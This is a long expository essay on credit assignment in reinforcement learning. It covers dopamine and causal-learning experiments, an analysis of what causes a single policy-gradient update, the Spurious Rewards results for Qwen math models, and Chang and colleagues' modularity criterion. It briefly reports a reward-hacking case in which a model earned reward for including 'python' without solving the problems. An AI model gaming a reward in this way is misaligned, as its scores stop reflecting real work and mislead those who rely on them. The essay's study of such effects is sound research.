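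Evolution is a counterexample by Demski's own account, because it improves policies directly. Its feedback is survival and reproduction, so nobody has to decide which genomes should do well. Engineers who imitate evolution must choose a criterion themselves, and an animal cannot use evolution's feedback during its own life, because that feedback includes the animal's death. Both points are correct, but reinforcement learning normally takes the reward as given. Engineers can then score whole policies over whole episodes and keep the best, as the Pittsburgh school did with rules, and no part of the process predicts anything. Demski's conclusion is most plausible for a learner that must improve within one unbroken life.

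A third objection is that the Shapley value already divides credit fairly among contributors. Demski replies that calculating it requires knowing what each combination of contributors would have earned. Li and colleagues got these figures from a simulator that could replay a run with other actions, but a learner in the real world has no simulator unless it learns a model. The Shapley value also measures what is lost when a part is removed, whereas an update depends on whether slightly more of that part would help. Methods that work back from the outcome similarly depend on prediction. The theoretical analysis in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, by Ramesh, He and colleagues, assumes a perfect hindsight model.

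So a predictor helps most learners greatly, though few need one. It also need not represent causes. A critic outputs a single number and does not record which events lead to which, although comparing its predictions across actions can still give a causal effect, as the exact advantage does. A world model predicts the next situation as well as the reward. Young's (2024) doctoral thesis gives theoretical and experimental results in which world models generalise better than value functions from the same data.

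### People who work out later what earned a reward

Some experiments test whether people use a model to work out which act mattered. In *Model-Based Inference of the Past Guides Model-Free Credit Assignment*, Rani Moran gives an example. You ask a colleague for help and she agrees. Later you hear that her son had a minor car accident that morning, so she was probably in a bad mood. You can now conclude that asking her works when she is in a bad mood, which you could not have known at the time.

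Moran, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment*, turned this into a game for 40 people, each of whom played 504 trials. Each of four objects opened two of the four rooms in a castle. A key, for example, opened the green and brown rooms, and a stove opened the green and blue ones. Each room held treasure with a probability that drifted over time. On most trials the player chose one object and saw its rooms open. On every third trial the player chose a pair of objects, and an invisible "ghost" picked one of the pair at random. The room that both objects shared opened first, so the player could tell which object the ghost had picked only when the second room opened.

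The researchers wanted to separate two ways of learning. *Model-free* learning stores a value for each object, based on the rewards that followed it. *Model-based* learning stores a value for each room and adds up the values of the rooms that an object opens. Suppose the ghost picks the key and the brown room contains treasure. The next trial offers the key against a phone that also opens the brown room. Model-based learning raises the value of both objects equally after that treasure, so any extra preference for the key must come from credit stored with the key itself.

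Treasure in the second room raised the probability of choosing the ghost's object again by 15.9 percentage points and the rejected object by 8.6 points, although the rejected object does not open that room. Treasure in the first room also favoured the ghost's object, even though players could not yet have known which object had opened the door, but this effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). When Moran and colleagues fitted a learning model to all the trials, people learned faster about the ghost's object than about the rejected one, and about as fast as on ordinary trials.

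These results support Demski's claim that the responsible act is often hidden when the reward arrives. They also show people using a model to identify that act, but not that people need one. The rejected object received more than half as much credit as the correct one, as would be expected if some players did not make the inference or made it only sometimes. A learner that always split the credit equally would still have found the better objects, but more slowly.

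According to *Efficiency and prioritization of inference-based credit assignment* (2021), when people had to infer a hidden first outcome, they gave less model-based credit for the second outcome, which they could see. *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference* (Deserno, Moran and colleagues, 2021) links this kind of inference to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain.

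*Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022) addresses the other difficulty with learning to act, which is that learners don't see what the alternative actions would have led to. After each outcome, participants may have used their model of the task to work out what they should have done. The evidence is that their ratings of the options changed in a way that their choices did not show.

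### Dopamine and the causes of reward

On the dominant account, dopamine signals a reward prediction error much like the temporal-difference error of an actor-critic learner. The brain would then contain something like a critic, and learning to act could borrow from it. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals learn mainly by looking backwards. When something important happens, such as a reward, the animal checks what came before it. Their algorithm, called ANCCR (for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), measures whether a cue precedes rewards more often than chance would allow and then converts the result into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

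$$P(\text{reward follows cue}) = P(\text{cue preceded reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

If a tone sounds 100 times and precedes all 10 rewards, the backward probability (that the tone came before a given reward) is 100%, and the forward probability (that a reward follows a given tone) is 10%. In this theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

The researchers measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward learning, while mice received drops of sugar water. They ran eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions. Four of them were:

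| Change in the experiment | Prediction-error theory | ANCCR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar arrives at random, many times | Response to sugar shrinks slightly | Response grows | It grew in every mouse |
| Delay from cue to sugar rises from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
| Sugar stops coming | Response to the cue disappears as licking stops | Response outlasts the licking | It outlasted the licking |
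| Two cues precede sugar, and dopamine is suppressed from the second cue onwards | No learning about the first cue | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

Jeong and colleagues found that all eleven favoured ANCCR. They caution, however, that temporal-difference models need an assumption about how the animal divides time and events into states, and that some unknown choice of states might fit the data. Earlier rat experiments had cast doubt on the idea that dopamine simply signals value. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), researchers triggered dopamine neurons artificially while rats were learning. The cues did not gain value of their own, but the rats came to associate them with the events that followed.

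"Causal" has a limited meaning here. The mice received sugar after a cue whatever they did, so these experiments studied how mice learn predictions that they might use to choose actions, not how they learn to act. Observing that an event precedes reward more often than chance is also weaker evidence of causation than an intervention would provide. In the toy chat model, for example, agreement precedes reward more often than disagreement does, but doesn't affect the reward. ANCCR can adjust for competing cues, but only those the animal has noticed.

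In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024) found that a causal-learning model also better explained dopamine in rats when rewards began to arrive without their usual cue. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) disagree. They trained mice to expect water 75% of the time after an odour, then gave some of them extra water without a cue. These mice licked less after the odour, and their dopamine response to it also fell. Another group got the same extra water, but after a different odour. Their licking after the first odour did not change, and their dopamine response to it fell much less.

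In both groups, the difference between the chance of water with the original odour and without it had fallen from 75 to 25 percentage points. A theory based on that difference alone therefore predicts the same result for both. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 settings of ANCCR, and none reproduced the pattern. Temporal-difference models did, once they included states for the wait between trials. Unannounced water makes the wait more valuable, so the odour raises the value by less. The researchers interpret the value just before the odour as a counterfactual prediction of the reward to expect if the odour had not appeared. They point out that in a fully observed environment without confounding, the average temporal-difference error equals the causal effect of an action. On this view, a critic that only predicts future reward can serve many of the purposes of a causal model.

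Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues replied for the other side in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026). They taught mice that either of two tones meant a 50% chance of sugar. One group then heard tone A without sugar until they stopped responding. When sugar followed A again, these mice relearned within a few trials, so the memory had survived. A second group also heard A without sugar, but still got sugar after tone B between those trials. These mice relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. ANCCR predicts this, because every reward that arrives without A before it weakens the backward link from reward to A. The memory survived when the researchers suppressed dopamine as B's sugar arrived. It was lost even when the rewarded B trials began only after the sessions with A had ended, which conflicts with models in which whether the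 memory survives is determined while the response to A is fading.

For the odour experiment, this reply also has to assume that mice treat odours predicting the same water as partly interchangeable, so that water after the second odour helps preserve the link to the first. With this assumption, ANCCR fits the results of Qian and colleagues, and the mice did learn the second odour unusually quickly. The explanation is reasonable, but it was proposed after the results were known. A direct test would vary how similar the two odours are and check whether this changes how well the link to the first is preserved.

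In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that mice that waited 600 seconds between trials took 8.8 trials on average to learn to expect sugar after a tone, while mice that waited 60 seconds took 94. Both groups therefore needed about the same total time, a regularity that standard prediction-error models do not predict. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after 3.6 trials in the first group and 36 in the second. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, had proposed a related theory that learning depends on how much a cue reveals about the timing of reward.

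In a standard temporal-difference model the learning rate is a free parameter, so a modeller could match these results by choosing a rate ten times higher for the widely spaced trials. Burke and colleagues instead derive the scaling from ANCCR, in which the amount learned from each reward is proportional to the time since the last one. Demski's argument about prediction concerns the direction of an update, which the observed outcome supplies. The size of the update depends on more than the outcome, and in these mice it varied with how rare the rewards were.

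## What counts as a cause of a single parameter update

In a neural network, too, the size and direction of an update depend on more than the outcome. The same reward for the same action can raise that action's probability, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### Everything an update depends on

Take a policy with two actions and one adjustable number for each, its preference. The probability of action 1 is

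$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1} + e^{\theta_2}}$$

so equal preferences give 0.5. The learner takes action 1 and receives a reward $r$. The gradient of $\log p_1$ is 0.5 for $\theta_1$ and −0.5 for $\theta_2$. With a step size of 1 and a baseline $b$, the update therefore raises $\theta_1$ by $0.5(r-b)$ and lowers $\theta_2$ by the same amount. The gap between the preferences becomes $r-b$, and the new probability is

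$$p_1' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r-b)}}$$

For a reward of 1, the probability rises to 0.731 if the baseline is 0, stays at 0.5 if the baseline is 1, and falls to 0.269 if the baseline is 2. The table starts from the case with a baseline of 0 and changes one thing at a time.

| What is different | Probability of action 1 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.731 |
| Sampled action: action 2, also with a reward of 1 | 0.269 |
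| Reward: 0 | 0.500 |
| Baseline: 2 | 0.269 |
| Other samples: the update averages this sample with one of action 2, also with a reward of 1 | 0.500 |
| Current parameters: action 1 starts at 0.9 | 0.917 |
| Optimiser memory: momentum of 0.9, after an update that lowered the gap by 1 | 0.525 |
| Step size: 0.5 | 0.622 |
| Clipping: the learner uses the sample twice | 0.731 with PPO's clipping, 0.856 without |
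| Random seed: it determines which action the learner samples | 0.731 or 0.269 |

Earlier gradients can also be a cause of an update, through the optimiser's memory. Adam, a widely used optimiser, computes each step from running averages of past gradients and their squares, so the parameters can change even when the current gradient is zero.

Some entries affect others. The seed affects the update only through other entries, such as the sampled action, which helps determine the reward. Earlier updates affect later ones because they produced the current parameters, which influence what the learner samples next.

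The baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but it can still change where learning ends up. Suppose both actions always earn 1. With a baseline of 0, the probability of whichever action the learner takes first rises to 0.731, and taking that action again raises it to 0.823. With a baseline of 2, the first action's probability falls to 0.269, so the learner will probably try the other one next. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls these behaviours "committal" and "non-committal", and shows that two baselines with equally noisy gradients can give quite different learning curves. For the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the update, the baseline that minimises noise can lead to the wrong final policy, while some larger baselines guarantee the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures commitment by how fast the probability of all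 other actions would shrink if the learner sampled the same action forever.

### Four replies to one prompt

With the usual division by the spread of the group's rewards, GRPO gives reply $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. If four replies earn (1, 1, 1, 1), every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes no gradient. (Programs avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the standard deviation.) Without optimiser memory or other groups in the batch, there is no update. Such groups are common even when the scoring is correct, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic scoring.

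If the replies earn (1, 0, 0, 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful reply gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If one more reply succeeds, giving (1, 1, 0, 0), the first reply's advantage drops to 1. The first reply earned 1 in both groups, so the drop comes entirely from the other replies' rewards.

### Dependence, contrast and share

People who ask what caused an update may mean one of three things. They may be asking whether the update would have been different without some event, which is the *but-for* test from law. They may be asking what difference the event made compared with a stated alternative. Or they may be asking how much of the update to attribute to each contributor, with shares that add up to the total.

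The but-for test correctly classifies everything in the table as a cause, so it doesn't help much in choosing between explanations. It also doesn't specify what would have happened instead. In the group (1, 0, 0, 0), for example, taking away the second reply's failure could mean that the reply was missing, which gives the first reply an advantage of 1.41, or that it succeeded, which gives the first reply an advantage of 1.

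A contrastive causal claim specifies the alternative that the cause is compared with. Suppose the baseline is 2 and action 1 has a probability of 0.5. A reward of 1 lowers that probability to 0.269, whereas a reward of 0 would have lowered it to 0.119 and a reward of 3 would have raised it to 0.731. Although the reward of 1 lowered the probability, it left the action more probable than a reward of 0 would have, and less probable than a reward of 3 would have. With a baseline of 1, a reward of 1 leaves the parameters unchanged, but it still has an effect compared with a reward of 0, which would have moved them. The question of what effect a reward had therefore has as many answers as there are alternatives.

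Shares work well for quantities that add. In the two-action example with a baseline of 2, the reward contributes +1 and the baseline −2 to the gap between the preferences. But the update is also a product of the step size, the advantage and the gradient, and setting any one of these to zero makes the whole update zero. With zero as the alternative for each factor, the Shapley value gives each factor half the credit if the list contains only the step size and the advantage, and a third if it also contains the gradient. The advantage's share therefore depends on how many other factors are on the list.

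Even when the contributions add, there can be more than one way to divide the update among the replies. Suppose the successful reply in the group (1, 0, 0, 0) was action 1, the three failures were all action 2, and the two actions were equally likely. The update is an average of four terms. The success pushes the gap up by 1.73, and each failure pushes it up by 0.58, because making action 2 less likely makes action 1 more likely. Half of the rise therefore comes from the failures if we count by terms. If we instead measure the effect of replacing each reward with 0, all of the rise comes from the success, because the failures already earned 0. Shares based on terms are also larger for replies with larger gradients, so tests of attribution methods have to control for gradient size.

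### Clipped, redundant and missing causes

Clipping can make the two ways of counting disagree completely. Suppose the four replies are all different, and treat each as a single action. On the first pass over the data, the learner has not changed yet, so no reply is clipped. Suppose that by a later pass, the successful reply has become more than 20% more likely than when the learner sampled it, while the failures have each become less likely by under 20%. With the usual limit of 0.2, PPO's rule then removes the successful reply's term and keeps the other three. The successful reply's share of this update is zero if we count terms. Yet if its reward had been 0, all four rewards would have been equal and the group would have produced no gradient. Deleting a clipped term therefore does not show the effect of that reply's reward, because the reward also affects the other replies' advantages.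 The reward would also have helped cause the clipping, through the updates in earlier passes.

Redundant causes are the standard problem for the but-for test. Many training programs limit the total length of a gradient. Suppose the limit is 1 and two samples have identical gradients of length 3. The update has length 1 with either sample or both, and length 0 with neither. Removing one sample changes nothing, so neither passes the but-for test, even though together they produce the whole update. Removing both reveals their joint effect, and the Shapley value credits each sample with half of it. Duplicated training examples cause the same problem when researchers trace a behaviour to its training data.

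Without such a limit, redundancy usually hides less of each reward's effect. If two identical replies both succeed in a group with rewards (1, 1, 0, 0), their combined push is 2. If only one of them had succeeded, it would have been 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15. The reward for each of these two replies is therefore a but-for cause of the update's size, but not of the reply becoming more likely.

"A reward that was never given" can describe two situations. In the first, action 2 would have earned 10 but the learner took action 1. Changing that 10 to 1,000 would make no difference to a policy-gradient update. In the second, the learner produced a reply that earned 0, and that reply enters the calculation like any other. In the two-action example with a baseline of 0, a reward of 0 does not change the parameters. In the group (1, 0, 0, 0), each 0 makes a reply less likely because another reply did better.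 A learned value function has a similar effect across time, since earlier rewards trained it to predict a reward that then did not come.

Contrasts are the best way to treat absences as causes because they specify which reward was missing and what it would have been. Under the but-for test, every reward that anyone could have given for the reply but didn't counts as a cause.

### Random rewards that improved a model at mathematics

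In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives a reward of 1 if a model's final answer matches the known answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced this reward with progressively worse ones and kept the rest of the training the same. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with 16 replies to each problem. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows the change after 300 steps.

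| What earned a reward of 1 | Change in MATH-500 accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | +13.8 |

Rewarding replies at random with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, instead of 0.5, also produced gains of 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, about one reply in each batch of 1,024 received a reward. With a probability of 0, nothing changed, because all the rewards in every group were equal.

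The wrong answers used as labels may have carried some useful information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the right ones, and that a model has to produce a readable answer to match any label. Random rewards carry no such information, so the researchers looked for an existing habit that training could have strengthened. Before training, 65% of the model's replies contained Python code, although the model could not run code and wrote down the output it expected. These replies were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. During training with random rewards, the share of replies with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

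To test whether the code mattered, the researchers made the untrained model begin every reply with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its accuracy by 15 points but lowered that of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. When they withheld rewards from replies containing Python, rewarding the answer format no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. Code was therefore one source of the gains but not the only one. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse.

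### Whether clipping explains it

A coin flip is independent of the reply, so every reply's advantage averages zero, and without clipping the average gradient is zero too. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping makes it nonzero. Their program made eight updates on each batch, so a word's probability could change between updates. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further upward pushes but not downward ones, so the average push is down. After a fall of more than 20%, the reverse happens and the average push is up. A word that starts at a probability of 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 before this bias pushed it down, which is impossible, so the bias can only push it up. A word that starts at 0.02 is pushed down on average once it passes 0.024. The bias therefore favours what the model already tends to write.

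When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, or made only one update per batch so it never applied, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though some runs with clipping disabled in the code still improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another, while accuracy stayed flat with two algorithms that lack GRPO's shortcuts. In a problem with two equally good actions, GRPO also drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, but REINFORCE did not.

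Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree. Using the settings of Shao and colleagues, they found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less persuasive than their experiments, because the ordinary part averages zero under random rewards, so a much smaller correction that always pointed the same way could still matter over hundreds of steps.

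Their alternative explanation is that stronger models lose less when rewards land on the wrong replies. If $n$ of the $G$ replies in a group are correct, the average loss in their model is $n(G-n)/G$. But this equals the total push that correct rewards would have given to the correct replies, so on average none of that push remains, whether the model is strong or weak. The formula for the spread of the loss helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less in a model that is nearly always right, but not why accuracy should rise.

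An average gradient of zero does not guarantee flat accuracy either, because probability is a curved function of the parameters. Suppose action 1 in the two-action policy has a probability of 10% and a coin flip sets the advantage to +1 or −1. The average change in each preference is zero, but after one update with a step size of 1, the average probability of action 1 is 11.2%. Accuracy averaged over seeds may therefore not be perfectly flat, even without clipping. This effect is not the bias that Shao and colleagues describe, because it shrinks quickly as the step size decreases and it favours unlikely actions.

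The results vary too much between seeds to tell how much of the gain is due to clipping, but they show that a run can improve without it.

### Memorised problems and low starting scores

Part of the gain may not have been an improvement in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and its continuations contained the right answer for 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed no problems word for word.

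Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards brought steady progress, random rewards brought small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Exact matches were too rare to learn from, so the correct rewards also gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. This experiment therefore differed from the original in its reward scheme as well as its problems.

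The starting score was also too low, because the researchers had tested the untrained model with a chat format it had not been trained on. Wu and colleagues found that the model already did much better without this format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found starting scores well below the official or standardised figures in most of them. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly tested. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from a meaningless prompt, with no training.

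In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to say that large gains from random rewards need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

However, contamination cannot be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OLMo-2 and obtained large gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They compared two saved versions of the model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training had begun on more specialised data. They trained both versions on the same stored replies with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of replies.

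| Source of the replies | Learner | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

This directly tests one entry in the list of causes. The replies and rewards were identical, so the difference between learners must come from their starting parameters. On the earlier version's replies, the run that reached 80% accounts for nearly all of the later version's average gain. The later version's other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. The comparison using the later version's replies is much stronger evidence, because no single run dominates it.

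The effect also depended on the prompt. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

### What the reward did

The rewards did cause the changes. A run that never gave a reward left the model exactly as it was, so the coin flips pass the but-for test for the training as a whole. They also determined which replies each update favoured. There was no match between the rewards and the right answers, so such a match could not have caused the gain.

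A causal claim about rewards has to specify which rewards are being compared. On MATH-500, random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points compared with no rewards, and correct rewards raised it by 7.7 points compared with random ones. Correctness could be said to have caused about a quarter of the total 29.1-point gain only if training with correct rewards first produced the random-reward gain and then added to it. The model's use of code suggests that this didn't happen. Code use kept rising under random rewards, but under correct rewards it rose sharply and then fell as the model became better at solving problems in ordinary language.

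A description of the reward is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. When Shao and colleagues rewarded replies only for containing the word "python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers within 20 steps and became better at mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, in which the scoring program rewarded both correct answers and wrong ones that contained "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct scoring. The tasks and exact rewards differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the rewarded word came with a method the model could already use well in Shao's experiment, whereas in Egashira's it let the model earn the reward without solving the problem.

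## The learning algorithm drawn as a causal graph

A single reward usually changes many parts of a policy, including parts that had no effect on that reward. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a burrito shop. Colette heats the tortillas, Remy adds the meat and Alfredo wraps the burritos in foil. One day the meat is contaminated, and customers who fall ill leave angry reviews. Remy should switch to another filling, but Colette and Alfredo should carry on as before, partly because the shop's quesadillas depend on their skills.

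Chang and colleagues asked which learning algorithms can change one decision without changing the others. They drew the whole algorithm, including its update rule, as one causal graph. From the graph they derived a test that can be applied by inspecting it, without training the learner.

### One graph for acting and learning

The causal model of the toy reply had fixed equations for Tone, Agreement and Reward. Someone could intervene to replace an equation, but nothing inside the model would. In a learner, the training program replaces functions in the equations after every batch of runs, so a causal graph of learning has to include those functions among its variables.

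The *model of execution* covers one run of the policy. Chang and colleagues split the policy into one function per action. Each function takes the current state and produces a bid, and a fixed selection rule uses the bids to pick an action. In a policy-gradient method, the bid is the action's probability. In an action-value method such as Q-learning, the bid is the long-run reward the learner expects from the action. The record of the run, $x$, contains the states, bids, actions and rewards.

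The *model of credit assignment* describes the learning step. A credit mechanism takes the record $x$ and the current functions $f$, and produces a feedback signal $\delta_t$, usually a gradient, for each step $t$. The update rule adds up the signals for each function and uses the sum to change that function.

These two models don't fit together directly, because a function is an arrow in the first and a value in the second. Chang and colleagues solve this by making function application a node of its own. The node, called APPLY, takes a function and an input and returns the function's output. In the shop, Colette's method and a cold tortilla both go into the node, and a warm tortilla comes out. One round of learning then looks like this:

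$$(f, \text{state}) \rightarrow \text{APPLY} \rightarrow x, \qquad (x, f) \rightarrow \delta, \qquad (f, \delta) \rightarrow f'$$

The new functions $f'$ produce the next run. Chang and colleagues call the joined graph the *algorithmic causal model of learning*. (The mechanised causal graphs that researchers use to analyse agents also turn functions into variables.)

### Independence between single objects

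Statistical independence describes how two variables vary over many cases. A training run has only one set of functions at each step, so Chang and colleagues needed a kind of independence that applies to single objects. They took it from *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008), which replaces probabilities with the lengths of descriptions.

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(a)$ of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Two unrelated random strings of 1,000 digits take about 2,000 digits to write down together. If the second string is the first one backwards, 1,000 digits and a short instruction are enough. The saving is the algorithmic mutual information:

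$$I(a : b) = K(a) + K(b) - K(a, b)$$

Two objects are algorithmically independent if the saving is zero, apart from a constant that does not grow with the objects. *Dynamic modularity* applies this to the functions after an update, given the previous run and the previous functions:

$$I(f'_k : f'_j \mid x, f) = 0 \quad \text{for all } k \neq j$$

Because the previous functions are given, anything they already had in common does not count. Only a link that the latest update created does.

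Chang and colleagues prove that dynamic modularity holds throughout training if and only if the functions start out independent and the feedback signals in each round are independent given $x$ and $f$. Independence here is defined by Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general, so they replace the second condition with d-separation. Their *modularity criterion* requires $x$ and $f$ to d-separate the signals for different steps. In practice, one looks for an intermediate quantity that the credit mechanism uses in more than one signal. Such a quantity is a fork in the graph. Because it is not part of $x$ or $f$, the path through it stays open and the criterion fails.

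### Which algorithms pass

Policy gradients fail because of the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This sum enters the update for every action available at that step, so rewarding one action in the earlier two-action policy also lowered the preference for the other. With more than two actions, penalising one can also make another less likely. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and an update with a step size of 1 and an advantage of −1 pushes the third answer down. The probabilities become 80.6%, 18.3% and 1.1%, so the second answer also loses probability, although it received no feedback. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and notes that negative updates of this kind occur in GRPO. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole replies.

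Methods that add up rewards over several steps fail because the same sum enters the signals for several decisions. These methods include learning from the whole return and using the multi-step advantage estimates common in PPO.

Single-step temporal-difference methods do better. The signal for a step depends on the chosen action's bid, the immediate reward and the highest bid in the next state. That highest bid is an intermediate quantity, but only one signal uses it unless two states in the run lead to the same next state. In that case, their signals share it and the method fails on that run.

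An algorithm that passes this test still lacks dynamic modularity if its functions share weights, because they are then not independent to begin with. For example, DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games, uses single-step credit but has one network for all actions.

| Method | Quantity shared between signals | Separate weights for each action? | Dynamic modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients, including PPO | Normalising sum | Usually not | No |
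| Multi-step temporal-difference methods | Sum of returns or advantages | Either | No |
| Q-learning with a table of values | None, if no two states lead to the same next state | Yes | Yes |
| DQN | None, under the same condition | No | No |

Training a language model with GRPO meets none of these criteria, because word probabilities share a normalising sum, the network is shared, and the whole reply gets a single advantage. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports that most recent algorithms for training reasoning also use GRPO's group normalisation, so they too make each reply's advantage depend on the rewards of the other replies in its group.

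### The burrito shop in numbers

Suppose the shop learns a value for each decision, without discounting, and each update replaces the old value with its new target. Tofu burritos earn 0.8. Meat burritos earned 1 before the contamination and earn 0 after it. The shop always chooses the filling with the higher value. The first four columns of numbers show single-step learning, and the last shows learning from the whole return.

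| Decision | Before | After 1 burrito | After 2 | After 3 | Whole return, after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the tortilla | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Add meat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add tofu | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrap a meat burrito | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrap a tofu burrito | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Learning from the whole return lowers the values of all three of the shop's decisions at once. If Colette had any alternative with a value above 0, such as serving the tortilla cold, she would switch to it and later have to learn to heat tortillas again. Single-step learning changes the value of one decision at a time. The value of heating falls only at the third burrito, and only to 0.8, the value of the best remaining burrito.

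Independent feedback can still be wrong. The single-step learner first lowers the value of wrapping, although Alfredo did nothing wrong. This is harmless in a table with separate entries for meat and tofu burritos. But if Alfredo's function were a neural network, lowering the value of wrapping meat burritos could also lower the value of wrapping tofu ones. The criterion cannot detect this because it treats each action's function as a single unit.

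### A gap between the graph and the definition

The conclusions against policy gradients and multi-step methods follow from the graph but not from the definition of independence. The definition takes the run $x$ and the functions $f$ as given, and the learner calculates the normalising sum and the return from these. A short program can therefore reproduce every feedback signal from $x$ and $f$, so knowing one signal does not make another any easier to describe. By this definition, the signals of a policy-gradient learner are independent too.

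The graph leads to a different answer because d-separation treats the return as an unknown common cause, even when everything that determines it is known. Chang and colleagues assume that the graph is faithful, meaning that every independence is visible in its structure, but that assumption fails here.

The paper's appendix contradicts itself on this point. Its list of assumptions describes the operations inside the credit mechanism as short, fixed programs such as addition and multiplication, and under that assumption every algorithm satisfies the definition. The lemma that introduces the graph assumes that these operations are *not* short, fixed programs. That assumption might make the verdicts correct, but only if addition counts as a source of unknown information.

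The criterion makes better sense as a claim about interventions inside the credit mechanism. Such an intervention holds the run and the functions fixed and adds 1 to some intermediate quantity. An error of 1 in the whole return changes the signal for every decision before the reward, whereas the same error in a single-step target changes only one signal. Read this way, the criterion identifies how far one piece of feedback can reach within one update, and its verdicts are correct.

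### Nine transfer tasks

To test whether modular learners adapt faster, Chang and colleagues needed a learner with single-step credit and separate weights. They used the cloned Vickrey society, an auction-based descendant of Holland's bucket brigade that Chang, Kaushik and colleagues had introduced in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Each action has its own bidder, a small neural network, and the highest bidder at each step gets to act. The winner pays the second-highest bid, and receives the immediate reward plus the winning bid at the next step. Under these rules, it is an equilibrium for every bidder to bid the long-run reward of its action. Each bidder also has a clone with the same weights, so a bidder with no close competitor can't greatly overbid and still pay very little.

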